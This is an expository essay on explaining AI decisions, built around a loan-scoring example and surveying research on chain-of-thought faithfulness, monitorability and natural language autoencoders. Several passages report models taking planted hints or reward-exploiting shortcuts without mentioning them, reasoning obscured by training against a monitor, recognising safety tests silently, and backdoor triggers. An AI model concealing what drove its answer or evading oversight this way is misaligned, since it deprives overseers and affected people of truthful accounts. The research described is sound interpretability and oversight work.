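# What an explanation of an AI system's decision process must contain

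## Decisions, explanations and the people who need them

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account of how or why the system got from a particular input to a particular output. Long before chatbots, banks scored loan applicants by formula, and refused applicants wanted to know why. Such explanations are harder to give for general-purpose AI, which means models that can do many kinds of task and were not built for one particular decision, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A lender can ask one of these models to assess a loan application, and a doctor can ask the same model for a diagnosis. Its developers did not write a rule for reaching either answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood.

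Two overlapping research fields work on the problem. Explainable AI develops methods for explaining a system's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour.

### A rule with four facts

Suppose a lender uses a fully transparent system that scores applicants on four facts and approves anyone with 6 points or more.

| Fact | Points if true | This applicant | Her points |
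|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 4 | No | 0 |
| No past default | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Long-held job | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Savings | 1 | No | 0 |

She could have both a long-held job and an unsteady income if, for example, she had worked on commission at one firm for ten years. She scores 5, and the lender refuses her.

The lender could truthfully tell her that she scored 5, show her the full rule with its points and threshold, or tell her that savings would have raised her score to 6 and changed the result. The score means little if she doesn't know the threshold. The full rule lets anyone recompute any case, but she would have to work out for herself what to do about hers. The explanation about savings gives her something to do, but omits that a steady income counts for four times as much. Even all three together would not explain why savings are worth 1 point.

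### From prompt to output

A language model also reaches its answer by arithmetic, only far more of it. Software first splits the text of the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's list: an attention term, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward term, which the layer computes from that token's own list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line, where h is the list and ℓ the number of the layer:

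h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. The model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The system draws the next token from those probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, then appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A refusal with a paragraph of reasons takes a hundred or more of these rounds, and each round uses everything the model has written so far.

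An AI system's decision process is everything inside it that leads from an input to a particular output. Because the process ends in a random draw, the same application can get different decisions on two tries. An explanation can then show why a refusal was likely, but not why the draw produced one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes a family of Chinese models. The larger model has 61 layers and uses a list of 7,168 numbers for each token at each layer. That makes at least 437,000 activations per token, so a loan application of 500 tokens produces more than 200 million before the model writes a word. What each layer adds depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, which would take a person about 50,000 years to read at one per second, and it uses 49 billion of them on any one token.

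Not knowing what a network's weights mean is a bigger obstacle than the time it would take to read them. The lender's rule also has weights (4, 3, 2 and 1), but reading them explains everything because a person attached each one to a named fact. Nobody did that for the network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the architecture that programmers specify, such as the number of layers and the learning algorithm, from the structure that emerges in training. An explanation needs to describe that emergent structure, and the source code describes only the architecture.

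The network's parts also don't correspond to distinct meanings. A single neuron, the smallest computing unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Even when researchers recover a mechanism, it can look nothing like a human method. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms.

The lender also has a fixed list of input facts, which the language model lacks. An applicant who writes "I joined the firm in 2009" implies that she has held her job for a long time. The model may also respond to her spelling, her postcode or the order of her sentences. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, described an early form of this difficulty in systems that take in pixels or thousands of medical variables. They expected explanation to be easy where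 everyone knows the relevant terms in advance, and difficult in litigation, where the list of relevant terms usually emerges only afterwards. They also warned that a system can easily reconstruct age or gender from data such as shopping patterns, so leaving a fact out of the input does not keep it out of the decision. Someone therefore has to decide what a language model's input facts are before anyone can report which of them affected the decision.

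### Justification, mechanism and origin

People use the word "explanation" for three things. A justification gives reasons why the outcome is acceptable. For example, the lender might argue that applicants below 6 points default too often for the interest it charges. A description of the mechanism gives the steps the system took to reach the outcome, which for our applicant were adding 3 and 2 and comparing the sum with 6. An account of origin covers how the system came to work that way. For example, an analyst may have picked the points by hand or fitted them to ten years of old loans.

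Doshi-Velez and colleagues define explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of the process that took a decision-maker from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. An explanation should let an observer learn how far a given input influenced the output, and so answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. None of this requires inspecting the system's internal workings. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, one can resubmit the application with only the race changed. They hold that if race played an improper part, the law requires no further explanation, though the company may investigate for itself whether bad data or a bad algorithm was the cause.

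Kästner and Crook think this kind of probing leaves out too much. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the image would correctly point to the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and could then predict the same mistake for other objects. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since Doshi-Velez and colleagues want to settle a dispute over one decision, while Kästner and Crook want to know whether a system is safe to use on cases nobody has tried.

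In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) starts from credit scoring and argues that a refused borrower should get what people expect from a judge: the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them. Nobody asks a judge to describe her neural activity, and he thinks a borrower can do little with formulas and weights. He is surely right about what most borrowers can use. But a justification can be legally sound and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A lender could write an excellent defence of a refusal that was actually based on the applicant's postcode, and the applicant could not tell from the letter.

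That is why researchers put so much weight on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the lender had blamed a short credit history, most applicants would have believed it, but the explanation would have been false because the rule doesn't use credit history. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since she will act on it.

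Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's rule by adding up. No check that simple exists for a language model, so researchers use indirect tests. The results of these tests can differ between tasks and between models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argued that the field had only a loose definition of faithfulness, and that existing tests measured whether a model's outputs were consistent with one another rather than whether its explanations were faithful.

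Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose to judge an explanation by what a reader can do with it: a faithful one should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. They gave 18 language models short cases, such as a patient's description or an employee's profile, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then had to predict the answer to a slightly altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

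gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that disappears, so a rise from 80% right to 85% is a gain of 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the four women were in the car's path instead, it swerved into the men.

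The gains are real, but the test covers only outputs. An explanation could predict the model's behaviour well by describing a pattern without giving the reason the model follows it. The experimenters also converted most of the cases from tables into prose, so each had a fixed list of features to vary. The cases are therefore more like the lender's rule than an applicant's letter.

### Four kinds of reader

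*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system into six roles, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies them to a loan-risk system. Developers create the system, bank staff operate it and act on its output, the applicant is subject to the decision, earlier applicants supplied the data, and examiners audit the result. Kästner and Crook add that opacity is relative to what someone knows and wants to know, so the same document can explain the decision adequately to an auditor but not to the applicant. Four readers matter most for deciding what an explanation must contain, and each uses it for a different purpose.

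The person affected must be able to contest the decision, so she needs to see the facts the lender recorded, since the quickest way to overturn the refusal is to show that she does have savings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on earlier legal scholarship to argue that an explanation can name the true causes of a decision and still be worth little to someone who cannot use it to challenge the outcome or get a mistake corrected. European law calls for explanations that are "clear and meaningful", a standard that technical output often fails to meet. Górski reports research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages of text with the most influential fragments marked.

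The sentence that helps the applicant most could mislead a developer who has to correct the system. Savings change the result only for people with her exact answers on the other three facts, so anyone who inferred from her letter that savings matter a good deal under this rule would be wrong about every other kind of applicant. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes letting experts who know nothing about neural networks correct systems too. He imagines a family doctor who asks a diagnostic model why it suspects a condition and learns that it linked fatigue to iron deficiency, as is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that the link does not hold for this patient's group and can ask for a fix. By that standard, a good explanation makes mistakes visible, even if that lowers the user's confidence. So far this is a research agenda, and no working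 product exists.

An auditor who certifies a lender's decision process needs to know how it will treat future applicants, and the full rule is ideal for this. Four yes-or-no facts make 16 kinds of applicant, of which the lender approves 7. An auditor who lists them all will notice that a person without a steady income must satisfy every other condition, which a letter to a single applicant would not show. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, however. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors can sometimes use statistics on outcomes instead, for instance to show that a lender approves more men than women with otherwise similar applications, though such statistics cannot establish who was at fault in a particular refusal.

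The remaining reader is another machine, such as a program that monitors a model and must predict what it will do next. The five predictor models in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues were readers of this kind. "You scored 5" is enough for a program that already has the rule, and a machine can also process an explanation far too long for any person to read.

### Four choices

A legislature, court or customer that requires an explanation has to choose between plain language, which the applicant can read, and formal mathematics, which an auditor can check. Unlike the lender's rule, a language model's decision process can't be put into either form without losing information.

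An explanation can be as short as four facts and a threshold, or as long as a list of 200 million activations, which no one could take in. A requirement therefore has to limit the explanation's size separately or leave the size to the party doing the explaining.

A limit on size forces omissions, and someone must decide which ones are acceptable. An explanation's completeness is the share of the factors determining the decision that it accounts for. The letter about savings is faithful in what it includes but far from complete. The largest thing an explanation might leave out is the origin of the rule behind the decision. Whether it may do so is a separate question, because two identical rules can have very different histories.

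Some questions are hypothetical. An applicant may ask what the decision would have been if they had had savings. A regulator may ask what the system would have done if its developers had trained it toward another objective or on other data. For the lender's rule, someone can work out the applicant's answer by hand, and changing the objective means changing a few numbers. For a language model, someone can answer the applicant by running the altered application. But to learn for certain what other training would have produced, they would have to train another model, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text.

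## Explanations in plain language

A refused applicant will usually want her explanation in ordinary sentences, which a language model can write at very little cost. The obvious source is the model's own writing, either its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before its answer) or its reply to a question afterwards. The alternative is a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Both produce fluent English that may or may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision.

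### The model's own account

A model's written reasoning is one of the inputs to its answer, which is a decent reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful. If the model writes that 3 and 2 make 5 and that the threshold is 6, those tokens help to produce the word "refused". But the application is also an input, and attention can bring in information directly from the applicant's letter without it passing through the written reasoning. A model could therefore refuse an applicant because of her postcode and still write out a correct sum.

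An explanation requested after the decision is less reliable, because the model generates it afresh from the whole conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a model answering a follow-up question can connect clues that it had not connected when it gave the original answer. The model also has to answer honestly, and people who suspect it of deception can't assume that it will.

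People can also give plausible explanations for choices they didn't make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one before asking participants for their reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those of people whose chosen face had not been swapped. The experimenters could tell the difference only because they had recorded the original choice separately.

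### Planting a hint

For language models, researchers get such a separate record by planting a hint. Suppose a model approves a loan application. A tester resubmits it with one added line, in which the branch manager says he would refuse it, and the model now refuses. Unless random token sampling caused the change, the manager's remark did. If the model's chain of thought discusses the applicant's unsteady income but never mentions the manager, it has left out what changed the decision.

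The published experiments mostly use multiple-choice exam questions, with hints that point to a wrong option. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted the models' answers without appearing in the explanations.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs, to produce "reasoning models" that routinely write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the same study, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in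 fewer than 2% of cases.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that consisted of added text moved the answer to the hinted wrong option 10,276 times. For each of those cases another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

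faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended heavily on the kind of hint and hardly at all on the size of the model.

| Hint added to the question | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
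| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The letter that an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to mention hints that looked like cheating and least likely to mention ordinary social pressure. This is bad for a lender, because the branch manager's remark is much more like the professor's opinion than like a stolen answer key.

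These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier experiment, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. His own two scoring methods also disagree. One began with a keyword search, and so gave credit for any mention of the professor's view, and it put faithfulness on that hint at 97.3%. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view, and it gave 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention an influence and still present the conclusion as independently reached, so testers have to decide whether to count that as faithful.

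An applicant would normally see only the model's final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought in the switched cases, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which may be too strong because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, a lender who keeps the chain of thought and sends only the final answer is likely to be withholding the more informative of the two.

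### Reasoning that makes no difference

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful by including steps that had no effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or removing steps. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps did not determine it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines this idea with a planted cue. Across 100 examples, the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 58. In another 37, the model already gave the suggested answer without the cue, and in the remaining 5 it kept a different answer. Adding the cue drastically reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even in those 37 examples. The number barely changed in the 5 examples where the model kept a different answer, but that is too few to support a conclusion. It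 seems that a cue can determine the answer while the model goes on writing reasons that no longer affect it.

A model's stated reasons may not change when its decision does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two experimental conditions, and compared the two chains of thought after removing the closing attribution. These pairs were 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. This should trouble an applicant, because the paragraph explaining her refusal could have explained an approval if its last line were different.

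### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Some researchers accept all this and still think chains of thought are worth reading. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argued the text can be highly informative even if it doesn't mirror the computation, provided it correlates with the behaviour an overseer wants to catch. The modest gains in prediction that Mayne and colleagues measured fit that view.

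*When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) gives a reason why the correlation might hold. A model can act on a simple hint in a single pass through its layers and then write any justification. If acting on the hint takes more computation than one pass allows, the model has to do some of it in writing, where a reader can see it.

They had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, using for each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. Since a model will sometimes pick the hinted option anyway, they subtracted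 that baseline:

unfaithfulness = share of answers that take the hint without mentioning it − share that choose the same option with no hint

With simple hints, this was between 0.03 and 0.38, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest value. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though it was given a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

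Models vary widely in what they can do in one pass. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought on several kinds of puzzle. When the models had to multiply long numbers without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 lost between 44 and 56 percentage points of accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. Models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. For every pairing of model and puzzle type, the rate at which the model took a hint without mentioning it was at most 30%.

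This is encouraging, but it depends on the models' habits as much as on necessity. Nobody told the models to hide anything, and Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can obscure the reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. Ordinary training can also have some of this effect. Dhoot and colleagues tested the simple hints on successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed the conflicting hint and wrote that it was going along with the hint. After the next stage, which trains on comparisons between answers, it followed fewer hints but more often made up a new argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The experiment also does not show whether a model ignored a complex hint or failed to work it out.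 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The necessity argument is also least helpful in the cases that matter most for discrimination law. A system may well need written reasoning to plan a complicated deception, but it needs none to respond to a foreign-sounding name or a poor postcode, and very little to add up four facts.

A model's activations can reveal some of what its chain of thought omits. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. Access to the model's internals improved detection, though how well it worked depended on the task. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so a lender would have to suspect that its model was using the postcode before building a probe to check.

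### From activation to text and back

Researchers can use verbalisers without already suspecting what they will find. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 describes an activation without anyone choosing a question. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. This one compresses the activation into English text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

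The system consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The researchers pick one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model, and record the activation h at a particular token. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The software inserts h at one position in that prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a text, z, of four or five short passages totalling under 500 tokens.

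The other copy is the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads z, without access to h, and outputs a list of numbers R(z) that should match h as closely as possible. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To compute it, one subtracts the two lists entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and averages over many activations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

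variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always gives the average. If that error were 0.50 and the trained system's loss were 0.15, the variance explained would be 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable English, or even to have any connection to the meaning of the activation. Unmodified copies don't work, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Ordinary texts are cut off at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the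 activation from the summary. This gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The verbaliser and reconstructor are then trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, as a curve is fitted to data. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction. This reward alone could turn the text into a private code, and in early runs without the warm start, some of the text became garbled while the score went up. Šekrst and Geld explain that a penalty guards against this by growing as the verbaliser's probabilities for each next token move away from what they were after the warm start. After training, variance explained reaches 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages or translating it into French lowers the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

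A variance explained of 0.7 means that the text accounts for 70% of the variance in one activation, at one token and one layer, not 70% of a decision. A fact that settles the outcome may account for very little of that variance. Describing every token of a 500-token loan application, even at a single layer, would take up to 250,000 tokens of text, and the researchers consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

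### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what a model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned rabbits repeatedly.

The researchers edited that text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction in activation space, Δ, that stood for the edit. They added it to the model's own activation at the line break, with a number α to set the strength:

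new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

When the edit was applied strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5. The text therefore described something that influences the rhyme, but imperfectly.

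Another case is closer to what a refused applicant would want to know. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do some arithmetic with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict or where its answer came from. According to the verbaliser's text, the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and was relying on that. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which shows how internal features contribute to one another and to the output. It confirmed that the earlier answer had contributed more strongly than the tool's result.

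The verbaliser's output also includes made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, it produced a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text did not mention. Such errors are frequent, and further training did not make them rarer. The general theme of a description is more often right than its names and quotations, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the output for recurring themes. That is sensible for researchers looking for leads, but an applicant could hardly accept a letter that had to be read this way.

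She might prefer to ask her own question, such as whether the model rated her a bad risk because she had worked on commission. Activation oracles are verbalisers trained to answer specific questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by around ten percentage points. The oracles also made up confident answers. One, examining a response about bypassing electronic locks, gave an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. A question supplies material for a plausible guess, so an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the postcode mattered is weaker evidence than an unprompted description that mentions the postcode.

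### Identifying a state and explaining it

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection than the one about invented details. A text can get a high reconstruction score by picking out the right activation without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description that says first that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the reconstruction.

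They think chains of thought have the same weakness. Training rewards a chain of thought when the answer is right, and it rewards a verbaliser's text when the reconstruction is close. A model can meet either condition while giving a false account of its own processing.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of the objection on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. He took the verbaliser's descriptions of activations from 40 conversations and compared them in pairs. The description from which the reconstructor produced the closer match to the true activation won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. He then had another model alter a single claim in each description, for example changing a user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance.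 The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the margin of error for the 35 usable conversations.

The size of the effects is more informative than the win rate. The reconstructor was far more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. Changing one claim to a false one increased the reconstruction's error, measured as an angle between activations, by 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees.

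The experiment is small, however, and Denamganaï has to assume that the verbaliser's original description is true, even though verbalisers make many false claims. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim should make no difference, which would pull the result towards 50%. He also tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, so claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter more for oversight, remain untested.

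Anthropic's researchers can fairly answer that they never relied on the reconstruction score alone, since they backed up each case study with a separate method. For the rhyme, they changed the activation and watched the output, and for the rigged tool, they used an attribution graph. Both methods give evidence about what a state does. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these checks, but reply that the explanation comes from the checks and that the text only provides claims to check. In the rhyme experiment, for example, the couplet showed that the edited words mattered, which the reconstruction score could not have shown.

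The dispute is harder to settle when the claim is about something like a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised safety tests without writing that it had. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of those tokens mentioned being tested. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The share for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the share, and pushing the activations in a direction associated with being tested raised it.

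Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they say nobody has shown that this state is a belief about being tested, since a state that only registered artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would respond in the same way. The gap they describe seems real to me, and it is widest for hidden objectives, where nobody has an independent record of the truth about a model in use. The gap is narrower for a loan decision, because the lender can change the postcode and run the application again.

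### What an activation contains that words can express

Verbalisers also depend on how much of an activation can be expressed in words at all. Gurnee and colleagues approached this in July 2026 with a method called the J-lens, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more inclined to produce. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain, the method estimates how a small change to an activation at one layer carries through, on average, to the model's final layer at the same token and later ones. That average effect is a matrix, J. The J-lens multiplies the activation by J and then converts the result into word probabilities in the way the model itself does at its last layer:

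lens(h) = softmax(W · N(J · h))

N rescales the activation's list of numbers, W turns it into token scores, and softmax turns those into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those the model is "poised to verbalize", though it may never write them. These tokens correspond to the part of the activation that the model can already put into words.

The J-lens returns single tokens, so it may return "black" when the model is processing a question about black holes. Gong and colleagues extended it by generating candidate phrases from such fragments and scoring each phrase against the activation. They tested this on five models with 2,400 prompts that required an unstated intermediate idea. The correct phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens. When they added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, it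 reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases for every model. Much of what the method missed was therefore present in the activations, but the search had not generated the correct phrase.

One of their examples shows that a model's answer can leave out relevant information. They gave a model two similar puzzles about people's ages, one of which contained contradictory statements. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but for the contradictory puzzle, the readout from its activations included the phrase "contradiction between the statements". An applicant whose letter gave two different start dates for the same job would want to know if the system refused her application because it detected that contradiction.

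How well words fit also depends on which part of the model they describe. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained verbalisers to describe individual features, the components into which a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits an activation. They used a judge model to check whether each description agreed with an existing label. At an early layer of a model with 27 billion weights, agreement reached 80.5% on one set of features with especially reliable labels and a little over half on broader samples. At a late layer of a model with one billion weights, it stayed below 7% on the broader samples. The labels came from another automatic method, so agreement does not show that either description is correct.

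Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a planted trigger that switches on different behaviour. Such a model may be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations, and a verbaliser built from that model might be unable to name it either. They call this speculative, and it caused no problems in their own audits. A firmer limit is that their verbaliser describes what an activation contains at one point, not the procedure that produced it. It would not reveal a method like the Fourier-based addition that researchers found in a small arithmetic model.

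### Getting the benefit of plain language

Despite these faults, an applicant can dispute an explanation written in plain language. If she reads that the model referred to a gap in her employment, she can reply that there was no gap. Researchers benefit too, because a readable description can suggest an explanation nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic's verbaliser led its researchers to a fault in Claude's training data, and helped automated auditors uncover the hidden objective of a model built to have one. The researchers had other ways of confirming these findings, so they did not need every sentence of the text to be reliable.

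If a law required plain-language explanations to be complete and faithful, no current method could certify that an explanation met that requirement. Hint tests detect omissions only of influences that the tester planted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites Tanneru and colleagues (2024), who found that guaranteeing a faithful chain of thought is computationally hard in general.

More modestly, Šekrst and Geld propose putting the part of a verbaliser's description that identifies a state in one field and the part that explains its role in another, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. They would also publish how often the verbaliser gets checkable claims wrong, as a minimum estimate of how often it is wrong about claims that can't be checked. In an audit, where a mistake is more serious than in exploratory research, they would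 record only tested explanations.

The same division would improve a refusal letter. The applicant can check "Your application mentions a six-month gap in employment" against her own copy. "We refused you because of the gap" is a claim about the decision process, so before sending it the lender should at least remove the gap from the application and see whether the model still refuses.

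## Explanations in formal mathematics

A mathematical explanation of a lending model can cover every loan application of a given kind, including those nobody has written yet. Deleting an employment gap from one application and rerunning the model shows only what happens to that altered application. Because the terms of a mathematical explanation have exact meanings, a program can check it, and two auditors should interpret it the same way. However, such explanations are often infeasible to compute for large networks, and understanding what they mean is harder than their advocates tend to assume.

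### Facts that settle a decision

The simplest formal explanation of a single decision is a sufficient reason, a smallest set of input facts that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Write x for the applicant's inputs, M for the system and S for a set of facts. S settles the decision if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S

and S is a sufficient reason if no smaller set does the same. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the term for any set that settles the decision and treat finding the smallest one as a separate problem. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it.

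Our refused applicant has no steady income and no savings, but she has a long-held job and no past default. Someone who lacks only a steady income scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and gets the loan, and someone who lacks only savings scores 9 and also gets it. Someone who lacks both can score at most 3 + 2 = 5, which is too low. "No steady income and no savings" is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, and the only one. She can't learn the points or the threshold from this reason, but she can learn that nobody who lacks both gets a loan, so any change that would have got her approved must involve at least one of them.

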